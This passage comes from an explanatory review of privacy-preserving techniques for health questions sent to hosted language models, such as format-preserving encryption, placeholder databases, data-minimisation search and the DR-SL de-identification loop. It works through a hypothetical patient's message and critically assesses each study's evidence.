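In a smaller test of 31 questions, the model answered all of them correctly when the encrypted values kept their format, 71% when ordinary encryption turned the values into random strings, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as a four-digit zip code. These results support keeping the format, but the team did not compare encrypted values with plain labels such as NAME_1, which are simpler and also tell the model what kind of item is missing.

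The translation scores do not measure how well the key alone restores values. The detector worked less well in French and German than in English, so the team looked up the encrypted names and sums in a table. In the story task, the detector missed odd-looking encrypted names such as "Paradise Arnoldo" in the answers. Encryption also turned the sum 6.07 into 7728491.89, which the detector struggled to recognise as money. A local table avoids these problems because the device knows exactly which strings to look for.

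None of the four tasks was medical. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that the quality of medical advice could vary significantly depending on how a system changes the message.

Prεεmpt also does not protect sensitive information that depends on context. The team's examples are a message that reveals a user's mental health problems and the sentence "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", in which no single word is sensitive. If Maria wrote that she cried every morning and had stopped seeing her friends, Prεεmpt would find nothing to encrypt.

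Prεεmpt has no good method for tenofovir either. Encryption would replace the name with a meaningless string or another drug, and adding noise would require a measure of how similar two drugs are. Prεεmpt's solution is to let the user exempt details that the answer depends on, such as a product code, so Maria's tenofovir would reach the provider as she typed it.

### HERALD: a private code for medical terms

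Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, encrypt the medical terms too. Their system, HERALD, runs on the hospital's side and uses two methods to choose which words to encrypt. A detector trained on medical text marks diagnoses, drugs, test results and similar terms. HERALD also labels each word's part of speech and adds nouns and numbers that seem important to the meaning, in case the detector missed a rare term.

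HERALD puts the text in lower case and reduces the chosen words to their dictionary form, so that "tumors" and "tumor" get the same code. It then encrypts each word with the hospital's secret key and puts markers around the result. Maria's message might look like this, with invented codes and brackets for the markers:

> i am [q7Lpd] [xw2Rda], [8k]. i had a [Rf3vu] put in at [t0] [Gz4e] [mB2qa] [Yw9cs] ago and take [hN5ktPz], [c8VrmXo2Lqe] and [Wd6sJy1bf]. can i take [u3KzeRg7n] for my [P0xd]?

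A model that had never seen these codes could tell only that someone takes several things and wants to add another. HERALD works because the same word always gets the same code, and because Sheth and colleagues fine-tuned every model, training it further on thousands of coded examples. A model can learn that abstracts containing a certain code usually concern cancer without ever learning that the code means "tumor". The words left readable, such as "had" and "take", show how the coded words relate to each other.

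The team tested HERALD on 14,438 medical abstracts, which the models sorted into five disease groups, and on multiple-choice questions from Indian and US medical exams. These are the accuracies with format-preserving encryption, which was among the best of the ciphers and hash functions they tried:

| Task | Model | Original text | HERALD | HERALD, answer options coded too | Every word coded except the options |
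|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | ClinicalBERT | 62.5% | 58.4% | n/a | 49.2% |
| Indian exam questions | Llama-3-Med42-8B | 76.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 53.1% |
| US exam questions | Llama-3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 56.3% | 49.7% | 39.3% | 34.6% |

On all three tasks, HERALD recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that the models lost when the team encrypted every word. But the exam scores depend heavily on readable answer options. A model that could not read any of the words in the Indian questions still chose the right option 53% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Maria's question has no list of options, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would answer it. In a further test, the models wrote out the full answer instead of a letter, but they were still given four options.

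None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. A hospital could run a model of that size on its own hardware and give it readable text. Nothing would leave the hospital, and the score on the Indian questions would have been 76.5% instead of 68.3%. HERALD makes more sense when the text has to leave the hospital. Sheth and colleagues suggest that several hospitals could pool coded notes on a rare disease to train one model, since none has enough patients alone. The hospitals would need the same key to produce matching codes, so anyone who stole it from one hospital could decrypt the notes from all of them.

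### What repeated codes reveal

The repetition that lets a model learn the codes also helps an observer guess what they mean. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 coded notes about patients with stents. Nearly all of these patients take aspirin and most take clopidogrel, so the two most common codes in the medication lists are probably those drugs. The observer can then use the common codes as context for working out rarer ones. A code that appears in 50 notes, often near the codes for hepatitis and liver tests, may well be tenofovir. A correct guess decodes that word in every note the hospital encrypted with the same key.

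Format-preserving encryption also makes each code as long as the word it replaces, so an observer can rule out drug names of a different length. Someone with access to the hospital's encryption software could encrypt a list of drug names and record the codes, without needing statistics or the key.

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use frequency analysis to infer what the codes mean, and that the readable words can reveal a diagnosis, as when a note says that a coded test "came back positive". In their security tests, no request to decrypt the text made a model claim to reveal the hidden words in any of 512 coded prompts. The codes also did not resemble the original words in the numerical representations that language models use. Neither test measured how often each code appears, so neither shows how well HERALD would withstand frequency analysis.

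Some of the methods tested are weaker still. Fuzzy hashing, for example, scored about as well as format-preserving encryption on several tasks, but it uses no key, so it is open to the guessing attack that the salt prevents in Boulanger's intensive-care system.

A hospital could use a different key for each patient to prevent an observer from counting how often a code appears across patients. But then the model could not learn from one patient's codes how to read another's, and HERALD would lose most of its benefit.

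### Keeping placeholders consistent over months

When an assistant remembers past conversations, placeholders also need to stay consistent from one conversation to the next. If Maria's device restarts its numbering with every message, DRUG_1 could mean aspirin on Monday and tenofovir on Thursday. An assistant that stored both messages would treat the two as the same drug.

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a database on the user's device. A small local model, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, finds the private details in each message and gives each one a type and a sensitivity level. The device replaces an email address with a label such as EMAIL_1, and a second address with EMAIL_2. The database keeps each pairing across conversations, so the provider's memory system can store facts about EMAIL_1 without receiving the address. When a label appears in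 an answer, the device looks it up and substitutes the original.

Users choose which levels to hide. The lowest level covers ordinary preferences, such as a favourite food, that don't identify anyone and would do little harm if leaked. The next covers details that could identify a person, and the one above it includes medical and financial records.

The team built a test collection with 200 users and over 155,000 private details. Hiding the details reduced the performance of several widely used memory systems by at most 1.6%. The local models were also better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at finding private details, but the team had trained the local models on data from the same collection, which gave them an advantage.

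MemPrivacy lacks Prεεmpt's main convenience, because Maria would need to protect the database, back it up and copy it to any other device she uses. In return, frequency analysis across patients becomes much harder, because each user's numbering is separate. The third drug in Maria's database is unrelated to the third in anyone else's. But if she chooses to hide medical details, tenofovir becomes a label again. The assistant could then keep that label in its memory for months, but without the drug's name it would have no basis for warning her about her kidneys.

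## Measuring how little a prompt needs to say: the data minimisation experiments

MemPrivacy lets Maria choose which kinds of detail to hide, but to choose well she would need to know which details the answer depends on. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026) measure this in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. For a given message and model, they search for the least revealing version of the message that still gets an equally good answer. The search gives a measurable meaning to "necessary" in the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

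### The problem and the three actions

Software first marks the sensitive spans in a message. It can then do one of three things with each span:

- **Redact** it, which means replacing it with a label that gives only its type. "New York" becomes "[GEOLOCATION]".
- **Abstract** it, which means replacing it with something more general. "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S."
- **Retain** it, which means leaving it as it is.

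Zhou and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

Here x is Maria's message and a is a list of actions, one for each sensitive span. Applying the actions gives the changed message, τ(x; a), which the model F answers. R puts the original details back into that answer. Priv measures how private the changed message is, Util measures how good the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest quality the user will accept. In Prεεmpt, by contrast, the user sets the privacy budget first and accepts whatever quality results.

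In the experiments, Util is pass or fail. For an open-ended request, GPT-4o compares the restored answer with the same model's answer to the original message, and passes it if it covers all the key points. For an exam question, the model has to pick the correct option five times out of five. The team decided against a looser standard because people in a user study noticed even small drops in quality.

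The search only has to pick the more private of two versions, so it needs no numerical score for Priv. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to make this comparison, using 4,840 pairs labelled by OpenAI's o3. On 150 pairs that people also judged, the small model's choices matched theirs 71% of the time. The match rate was 89% on the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the people agreed with each other. People often disagree about which version reveals more, so the "least revealing" version depends partly on whose judgement the model was trained to copy.

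### Searching Maria's message by hand

If the software marks eight spans in Maria's message and can take any of three actions on each, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible versions. The search skips most of them by working in two stages.

In the first stage, the search changes one span at a time and leaves the other seven unchanged. If the answer fails the check whether the span is redacted or abstracted, the search freezes that span, so it stays in the message. The outcomes below are invented but follow from the drug interactions in the first section.

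| Span | Redacted alone | Abstracted alone | Strongest action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Pass | Pass ("a woman") | Redact |
| 67 | Fail, no warning about age and bleeding | Pass ("in my late sixties") | Abstract |
| St Anne's | Pass | Pass ("a hospital") | Redact |
| three months ago | Pass | Pass ("this year") | Redact |
| a stent | Pass | Pass ("a medical device") | Redact |
| aspirin | Fail, no advice on timing | Fail ("a painkiller") | Retain |
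| clopidogrel | Pass | Pass ("a blood thinner") | Redact |
| tenofovir | Fail, no kidney warning | Fail ("an antiviral") | Retain |

The stent and clopidogrel both pass because the model can infer each from the other. A patient who had a stent three months ago probably takes a second anti-clotting drug, and a patient who takes aspirin and clopidogrel after having something "put in" probably has a stent.

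The second stage starts from the most private version that the first stage allows:

> I am [NAME1], in my late sixties. I had [HEALTH1] put in at [AFFILIATION1] [TIME1] and take aspirin, [HEALTH2] and tenofovir. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?

This version fails because, with the stent and clopidogrel both hidden, the model cannot infer that there is a second drug against clots, so its answer understates the risk of bleeding. The search then creates six new versions, each relaxing one span by one step, from redact to abstract or from abstract to retain. It puts them in a queue with the most private first, as judged by the comparison model.

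Suppose the version with "a hospital" comes first. It fails too, so the search adds that version's relaxations to the queue and tests the next version, which replaces [HEALTH2] with "a blood thinner". The answer now includes a warning about bleeding, so it passes and the search stops. The search has tested 19 changed messages, 16 in the first stage and three in the second. In the final message, Maria's name, the hospital, the date and the stent are redacted, her age and clopidogrel are abstracted, and aspirin and tenofovir remain.

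So the search keeps the word that Maria most wanted to hide. It never tries "a medicine that can harm the kidneys", because GPT-4o writes only one general term for each span in advance, and its instructions do not ask it to preserve the information needed to answer the question. The result is a minimum only among the three versions of each span the software can choose from.

The check can also miss harmful advice that appears only in the second answer. If the prompt identifies Maria's drug only as "a blood thinner", the model may suggest omeprazole, which she should avoid. GPT-4o's instructions are to look for key points that the second answer fails to address, so an answer that covers them all could pass despite an added harmful suggestion.

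### What nine models tolerated

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 533 prompts with nine models. They took 176 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and 139 from WildChat, a set of logged chatbot conversations. These prompts were open-ended, and each contained at least three kinds of personal detail. The rest were multiple-choice questions, with 108 from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and 110 from CaseHOLD, a legal test.

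The table shows the share of spans each model did not need. The last column comes from the appendices to the paper's first version (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which has the same title.

| Model | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: abstracted | Open-ended: retained | MedQA: health details redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 96.9% |
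| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 88.3% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 24.1% |

The team concludes that more capable models tolerate more minimisation, which would be useful because the most capable models are the hosted ones, where hiding details matters most. But the trend depends heavily on the smallest model. The other eight follow it less closely, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen worked with less information than the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE. A weak model's answer may also change whenever its prompt does, so a failed check does not prove that the model needed the hidden detail.

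Most people who write to a chatbot could leave out a lot of detail. But hiding every marked detail often spoiled the answer, so a filter that blanks everything it finds would not be good enough.

### What the results show about health questions

Only 55 of the 2,009 sensitive spans in the open-ended prompts were health information, while about 80% were names, places, organisations or times. GPT-5 did not need 49 of the 55 health spans, but the tables do not separate medical questions from other requests, such as polishing a letter that mentions an illness.

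MedQA looks like much better evidence. The detector's instructions define health information as details of a person's "health status, medical conditions, treatment records, and health insurance information", which covers symptoms. Health information accounts for 743 of the 976 spans in the MedQA questions, or about seven per question. For GPT-5, the search redacted 709 of these, abstracted 20 and retained 14, and the model still answered every question correctly.

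GPT-5 can't diagnose or treat patients in general with almost no information about their symptoms, so this result can't be taken at face value. Several features of the test make it easier than it looks.

The model still chose among fixed options, as in HERALD's exam tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested how much options help on 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar collections. When they withheld the options and had a judge model mark the written answers, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

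The models' training data may also have included the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. The strongest models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. Memorisation cannot explain most of their exam scores, because every model gave most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct. But those scores come from complete questions, and when the search has blanked out the case, a model that recognises the options can answer without the symptoms. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of contamination needs more attention.

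The team kept a question only if all nine models answered the original correctly in all five runs. The aim was reasonable, since any later mistake would then be due to the hidden details and not to a hard question. But one of the nine models has only half a billion parameters, so the rule removes nearly every question that takes much medical knowledge. Some questions may also have survived through lucky guesses. The team ran the filter at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same answer each time, so a lucky guess would usually repeat across all five runs. The filter probably also favours familiar questions, as Nananukul and Kejriwal's models were on average 7.8 percentage points more likely to reconstruct a question they answered correctly than one they got wrong.

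A lucky guess can end the search too early, because the search starts with nearly everything hidden and stops at the first version that passes. A model that always guessed option B would pass at once whenever B was correct, and the search would record that none of the symptoms were needed.

To help separate these explanations, the team could delete the whole case, leave the options, and count how many of the 108 questions GPT-5 still got right. A high count would mean that the case details did not matter for these questions. As it stands, the MedQA result shows that easy exam questions contain a lot of spare information, but it gives patients no reason to leave out a drug or a symptom.

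### Attempts to recover the hidden details

The team also tested whether an attacker could work out what the search had hidden. It gave two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the changed message and the list of replacements, and asked them to guess the original text for each replacement or answer "Unknown".

| Prompts | Correct guesses, redacted spans | Correct guesses, abstracted spans |
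|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| CaseHOLD | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| ShareGPT | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| WildChat | 7.7% | 11.9% |

In a second test, the attackers had to quote details of a given type. On MedQA, their first guess at a health detail was right 91.6% of the time with the original question and 2.9% with the minimised one. GPT-5 did no better when it attacked its own minimised prompts, with success rates in the low single digits.

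The team takes the gap between the two columns as support for redacting first. The columns are not quite comparable, though, because the search abstracts a span mainly when the answer fails without it. Such spans tend to be closely tied to the rest of the message, which would make them easier to guess under any replacement.

Low recovery rates are also weaker evidence of privacy for a diagnosis than for a name. The attackers had to find the patient's original words, but a provider could learn the illness without them. On MedQA, GPT-5 still answered the minimised question correctly, and the correct answer is often the diagnosis or the treatment. Restoration happens on the user's side, after the provider's server has produced and perhaps stored that answer. In Maria's case, the provider would learn as much from an answer that discusses tenofovir and the kidneys as from her question.

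### Models that choose for themselves

A practical tool would have to choose an action for each span without trying hundreds of versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose directly, telling them to hide as much as possible without hurting the answer. They excluded Qwen2.5 0.5B, which could not follow the required format, and compared each choice by the other eight models with the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5.

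The models mostly disclosed more than that minimum, and almost always did on MedQA. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-5 redacted only 13% of the spans, although the search had shown that it could do without 86% of them. It abstracted 58% and retained the rest. GPT-4.1 abstracted 961 of the 976 MedQA spans and redacted two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet retained 721 of the 743 health details.

The wording of the instructions did not cause this preference for abstraction. GPT-5, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 7B behaved almost exactly as before when the team removed the sentence that told models to prefer stronger protection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know which information they need to solve a task.

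That explanation fits the open-ended prompts, where models kept places and dates that made no difference to the answer. It is less convincing for MedQA. A doctor who had to decide in advance which symptoms to pass on to a colleague would rightly pass on nearly all of them. The search could discard symptoms only because it already had the answer key, so calling Claude's choice oversharing relies on hindsight.

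When a model chose directly what to hide, it sometimes hid more than the search had and still got a good answer, mainly with open-ended prompts. So the search does not always find the true minimum, and the percentages in the first table could be too low for some prompts.

### Why the search is not a privacy tool

The search needs a reference answer to compare each new answer against. For an open-ended message, the reference is the model's answer to the full original, so Maria would have to send the provider everything before finding out what she could have left out. The first stage would then repeat the disclosure. Each of its 16 test messages changes only one span, so 14 of them would contain her name. For an exam question, the reference is the correct answer, which Maria does not have.

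Maria could run the search with a local model instead of the hosted one. This is more plausible because the team found that different models could do without largely the same spans. However, the local model's answer to the full message would have to be good enough to serve as the standard, and in that case Maria could simply read that answer.

The paper calls the search an oracle and uses it to measure how much minimisation is possible. Its results could also be used to train a small model that runs on the user's device and chooses the actions, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers release such a predictor with each of their models. The device would still need a way to decide whether a rewritten message is fit to send. DR-SL, described in the next section, makes that decision automatically.

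### Rescriber: letting the user choose

Two of the same researchers had earlier worked on Rescriber (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a Chrome extension that leaves the choice to the user. It highlights personal details as someone types a message to ChatGPT, and the user can redact or abstract each one, or undo the change. For example, if someone asks for a day's itinerary in New York and gives a street address, Rescriber can replace the address with "near Central Park". It restores redacted details when it displays the conversation.

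The team tested two versions with 12 ChatGPT users. One version used Llama 3 8B, which can run on an ordinary computer such as a Mac Mini. The other used GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model, as a benchmark. Each participant used both versions on a prompt that the researchers had written and on a real ChatGPT prompt.

Both versions reduced unnecessary disclosure in every prompt. The GPT-4o version reduced it more because it detected more of the details, yet participants rated the two about equally for helpfulness and for how willing they would be to use them. The researchers see this as evidence that small local models are good enough for the task. The similar ratings are also a warning, because participants did not seem to mind, or perhaps notice, that one version missed more. They said that thorough detection mattered most to their trust and that they would rather the tool flagged too much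 than too little, but users can't easily judge thoroughness from the highlights alone.

Participants also said the highlights made them more aware of what they were sharing. The study included only 12 people and did not focus on medical questions, so it provides little evidence of how patients would use the tool. Rescriber would also let Maria hide tenofovir with one click, repeating the mistake in her discreet message.

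### A local gatekeeper for health questions

Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Your Conversations*, tested a tool specifically on health questions. Their "gatekeeper", a small local model, rewrites each question to remove identifying details before GPT-4o receives it. It rewords the question instead of replacing them with labels, because the team thought that gaps would make a conversation confusing. The tool doesn't restore the details afterwards, so the answer refers to the reworded question.

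The researchers took 120 real consumer health questions from two collections, one of them from the telehealth company HealthTap. The questions ranged from about 25 to 320 tokens, with 30 in each of four length bands. Few contained identifying details, so the researchers added some by hand. They compared two gatekeepers, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (a 2.2 GB download) and Google's Gemma 2 (5.4 GB), on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

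The team measured how similar the reworded question was to the original, and how similar GPT-4o's two answers were to each other. Gemma 2 preserved the meaning better than Phi-3.5, although the difference was smaller for the answers than for the questions. The gatekeeper added a few seconds of delay. In early tests, the local models sometimes added details to the question that the user had never mentioned, so the team instructed them not to.

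Similarity between answers is a poor measure of their medical quality. If the gatekeeper removed tenofovir from Maria's question, GPT-4o's answer would lose only a sentence or two about her kidneys, so the answers with and without the drug would still score as very similar.

The simulations did not measure privacy. Uzor and colleagues say they had no objective measure suited to the task, and left the question to a user study. But they had added the personal details to the 120 questions themselves, so they could have counted how many remained after the rewriting.

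In the user study, 39 students and university staff each asked three health questions with each gatekeeper, for a total of 234 trials. They included made-up private details in their questions and rated the results. Most participants strongly agreed that the gatekeeper had removed their private information and kept the meaning of the question, and that GPT-4o had understood them. They were slightly less happy with the waiting time. These ratings show that participants found the tool usable. They could see whether the gatekeeper had removed an invented name, but would have found it harder to judge whether the remaining details could identify someone. The survey did not ask whether the advice was medically correct.

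## Testing a rewritten message before it leaves the device: DR-SL

Uzor and colleagues' gatekeeper sends whatever its local model writes. A safer tool would check each rewritten message on the user's device first.

Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, built a check of whether a rewritten document is still good enough to summarise. Their software adds metric-differential-privacy noise to a document that the user wants summarised. A small local model summarises both the original and the noisy text, and a predictor uses the results to estimate how good the hosted model's summary would be. If the predicted quality is low, the user can reduce the noise or, if company policy forbids that, keep the local summary and send nothing. On 1,500 news articles, 16% of the best version's estimates were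 badly wrong, compared with 36% for a predictor that used only the noise setting. Checking first also saves the user from sending several noisy versions, each of which would weaken the privacy guarantee. The software does not test what a reader could work out from the noisy text.

Hu, Yu and Wang test both in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (September 2026), which presents their system, DR-SL. The paper opens with a stent patient, much like Maria, who asks for advice on exercise.

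### Rewriting and attacking on the device

DR-SL first lists the sensitive details. It uses patterns to find phone numbers and similar items, and a local model with 35 billion parameters to look for names, addresses and quasi-identifiers. The model then reads the message again for anything it missed. On 480 test messages, this step found 95.1% of the sensitive details. It also flagged about two harmless values per message, which reduces usefulness somewhat but not privacy. In Maria's message, it might list the same eight details as in the previous section's example.

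The system then rewrites the message, removing some details and generalizing others, so that 67 might become "in her sixties". Next, the local model acts as an attacker, using only the rewritten text to answer questions such as how old the patient is and which drugs she takes. DR-SL asks at least 75 questions per message, so it would ask ten about each of Maria's eight details.

Leakage is the share of questions the attacker answers correctly. To allow for luck, DR-SL calculates a 95% confidence interval for leakage and requires its upper end to be at most 5%. With 75 questions, the upper end is 4.9% if the attacker gets none right and 7.2% if it gets one right, so one correct answer is enough for the message to fail.

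The local model also checks whether the rewrite is still useful. It writes questions about the task, answers them using the original message and again using the rewrite, and counts how often the answers agree. For Maria, one question might be whether a common painkiller could make her bleed. Unlike the search by Zhou and colleagues, this check doesn't need the hosted model's answer to the original message.

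If the rewrite is too vague, DR-SL first makes it more specific. It then further hides the detail that leaks most and keeps the change only if the message stays useful enough. Otherwise, it tries once to make the text more specific elsewhere, and if that fails, it adds the detail to a list of leaks it could not fix. A limit on the number of rounds (29 for Maria's eight details) ensures the loop ends.

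A message that fails goes to a person, with a report of the details that still leak and the questions that exposed them. In a hospital this could be a privacy officer, and at home it would be Maria, who could decide whether a good answer is worth revealing tenofovir. The loop took 203 seconds per message on average, which is slow for a chat.

### The scrub and the outside attackers

After the rewritten text passes the loop and before it is released, a fixed program, which Hu and colleagues call the hard line, searches it for every value on the list of sensitive details and replaces any that remain. The program compares strings, so it works the same way however good the local model is.

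Two stronger hosted models, Qwen3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, then attack the scrubbed text. If they recover too much, or if scrubbing has made the message useless, the message goes to a person.

The outside test discloses the rewritten text to the models that run it. Hu and colleagues therefore propose using a tester that the user trusts as much as the provider that will answer the question. If the provider runs the test itself, a failed test can stop further processing, but the provider has already seen the text.

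### When no rewrite can work

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on every possible rewrite:

I(D;T) ≤ I(D;S) + I(X;T|S)

X is the original message, D is the rewritten one, S is the sensitive details and T is the information the task needs. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. One bit is enough to answer a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

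What the rewrite D reveals about the task is at most the sum of what D reveals about the sensitive details S and what the original message X reveals about the task beyond S. The proof splits what D reveals about the task into a part that comes through S and a part that S doesn't cover. The second part can't be larger for D than for X, because D is made from X.

If the facts needed for the answer are the same facts the user wants to hide, the original message contains no other information about the task. Every bit of task information a rewrite keeps then reveals at least one bit about those facts, so no rewrite can be both private and useful.

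Suppose Maria wants to hide which drugs she takes but needs to know whether they call for a kidney warning. Her drug list determines the answer, so a rewritten message can get her the warning only by revealing something about the list, though it need not reveal much. If there were 1,000 equally likely drugs and 100 of them could harm the kidneys, naming the drug would reveal about 10 bits, while saying whether it is one of the 100 would reveal about 0.5 bits on average. The rewrite can therefore say "a medicine that can harm the kidneys." Aspirin is harder to hide because the FDA's advice on timing is specific to it, so a phrase precise enough to prompt that advice would also identify the drug. If Maria doesn't mind the provider knowing about the aspirin, she can resolve the conflict by taking it off the sensitive list.

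The inequality explains the conflict, but it can't determine whether a particular message has an acceptable rewrite. Hu and colleagues conclude that none exists when the required utility exceeds the permitted leakage plus the second amount. But their thresholds for utility and leakage are shares of questions answered correctly, while the inequality is in bits, so the comparison mixes units.

### What the loop achieved, and what it missed

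The team ran the loop on 400 invented messages about medicine, banking, travel and law. Average leakage, as measured with the local attacker, fell from 45.7% to 30.4%, including the messages that failed. The pass rate was 37.5% overall, 57% for legal messages, 53% for banking, 30% for medicine and 28% for travel. Hu and colleagues take the low medical figure as support for the inequality, since medical advice depends heavily on the details a patient would want to hide.

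Passing the loop did not reliably mean a message was safe. In a separate test on 160 messages, the loop passed 70, but the outside attackers recovered between 43% and 49% of the sensitive details from those 70. A search of the rewritten texts found that 159 of the 160 still contained sensitive values word for word, about three each, because the rewriting step had replaced one mention of a value and missed the repeats. If Maria's message had ended "I have taken tenofovir for years", the rewriting step could have removed the drug from her list but left it in that sentence.

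This also weakens the medical figure as evidence for the inequality. The team built the benchmark to make every quasi-identifier matter to the task, so by their own argument almost nothing should have passed. The 37.5% is better explained by an attacker that missed visible values.

Hu and colleagues expected stronger attackers to recover more than local ones. On 290 unmodified messages, the local model recovered 49.0% of the details and a strong hosted model recovered 67.0%, a gap of about 18 percentage points, which they planned to add to the local score as a correction. But on the rewritten messages that had passed, the gap was about 44 points, so the correction would have been much too small. A different local model, with 27 billion parameters, did little better than the first on unmodified text.

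Much of the gap came from how the team had phrased the questions. When they asked the local model to act as an attacker, it answered "unknown", but when they asked it to list every personal value in the same text, it listed 99.2% of those that remained. The team reran the 160 messages with the listing question, and the number that passed fell from 70 to 8, none of them medical. Six legal messages among the eight still leaked 32% of their details to the outside attackers, including a law firm's name. A hospital using this stricter version without the later steps would have had to send 152 of the 160 messages to a person.

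In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to hide traits such as age and occupation, while a copy of the model acted as attacker. When they penalised the rewriter only for the attacker's correct guesses, it learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead that attacker, and a stronger model could still use them. On a set of difficult texts, the stronger model inferred 43.0% of the traits, compared with 37.7% when the training had penalised any confident guess, right or wrong. DR-SL also counts only correct guesses, so it could have the same weakness. The effect is probably weaker because DR-SL doesn't train a model against its attacker, but it does keep revising each message until that attacker fails.

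A local attacker can also flag leaks that don't exist. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that small models did this and then deleted harmless text to remove the supposed leaks. They added an arbitrator step, in which the same local model rates each claimed leak and ignores the doubtful ones. They tested this on real Reddit posts in which people disclosed health conditions, with a 685-billion-parameter model as the outside attacker. It inferred the condition from 49.4% of the original posts, 15.9% of those rewritten without the arbitrator and 11.4% of those rewritten with it. The arbitrator also raised utility slightly, from 0.82 to 0.86.

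DR-SL's theory can't make up for a weak attacker either. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a text must leak, given how often an attacker succeeds, but they note that such bounds "certify leakage, never safety". If a detail has 100 equally likely values and an attacker guesses it correctly 5% of the time, the text must have leaked at least 0.06 of the detail's 6.64 bits, but it may have leaked all of them.

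### What remained after the scrub

The scrub deleted the listed details that remained in the messages. Both outside attackers then recovered nothing in at least 12,000 questions across all 160 messages, including those that had failed the loop. Hu and colleagues report this as "zero literal leakage", but the result is narrower than that phrase suggests because the scrub deletes the same strings that the attackers have to recover. It doesn't cover details missing from the list, which are about one in twenty, judging by the extractor's recall.

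The scrub also cut the messages' utility from the reported level of about 0.97 to 0.000 on all 160 messages. The model had been answering the task questions from the sensitive values left in the text. Hu and colleagues withdraw the claim that the loop cuts leakage while preserving utility, except for unscrubbed text. After the full chain, DR-SL could not have released any of the 160 messages automatically.

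The team then tried a simpler method on the same messages, using fixed rules to generalise every mention of every listed detail. The table compares it with other approaches. "Exact answers" is the share of task questions that a model answers with the right value. For "useful advice", a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the changed message supports the same advice as the original.

| Version of the message | Details recovered by outside attackers | Exact answers | Useful advice |
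|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77–79% | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| After the loop, before the scrub | 41–44% | about 0.97, partly from leftover values | not reported |
| After the loop and the scrub | 0% | 0.000 | not reported |
| Every listed detail generalised | 0% | 0.033 | 0.431 |
| Placeholders | 0% | 0.000 | 0.228 |
| Random values of the same type | 5–6% | 0.075 | 0.188 |

With fuller rules for turning numbers into ranges, the exact-answer score for generalising rose from 0.033 to 0.276, but it was only 0.152 for medical messages. "In her sixties" is marked wrong if the expected answer is 67, though it would be good enough for Maria, so the usefulness score is a fairer measure. Two raters, both among the paper's three authors, scored 40 of the messages for usefulness without knowing which method had produced each version. Generalising averaged 0.487 and placeholders 0.144, so even by this measure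 generalising lost about half of the original's value.

All 160 messages were a worst case because the answers depended on every quasi-identifier, so the team wrote 120 more in which only about 40% of the sensitive details mattered to the task. Generalising by fixed rules, without the loop, let the team release 81 of these (67.5%) with no measured leakage, compared with 70 for placeholders under the same rule. All 30 banking messages qualified, but only 14 of the 30 medical ones did. Banking questions often depend on an amount, which is still useful as a range, whereas medical questions often depend on a disease or drug, which can't be given as a range.

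The 67.5% release rate depends on a lenient threshold. A message needed a usefulness score of 0.5, which the judge's instructions define as advice of "clearly limited but still valuable" usefulness. A version of Maria's message that lost the kidney warning but kept the bleeding warning might well score 0.5, and DR-SL would release it. With a threshold of 0.6, the release rate falls to 46.7%, and if the rule uses exact answers it falls to 24.2%.

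The judge also had to read the original message to compare it with the rewritten one. In these tests the judge was a hosted model, which was harmless because every message was invented. With real patients, the judge would have to run locally, and the release rate would depend on a weaker model's judgments. The invented messages are also a limitation because the medical ones are exam questions with made-up personal details, while real patients write less tidily, repeat themselves and mention relatives.

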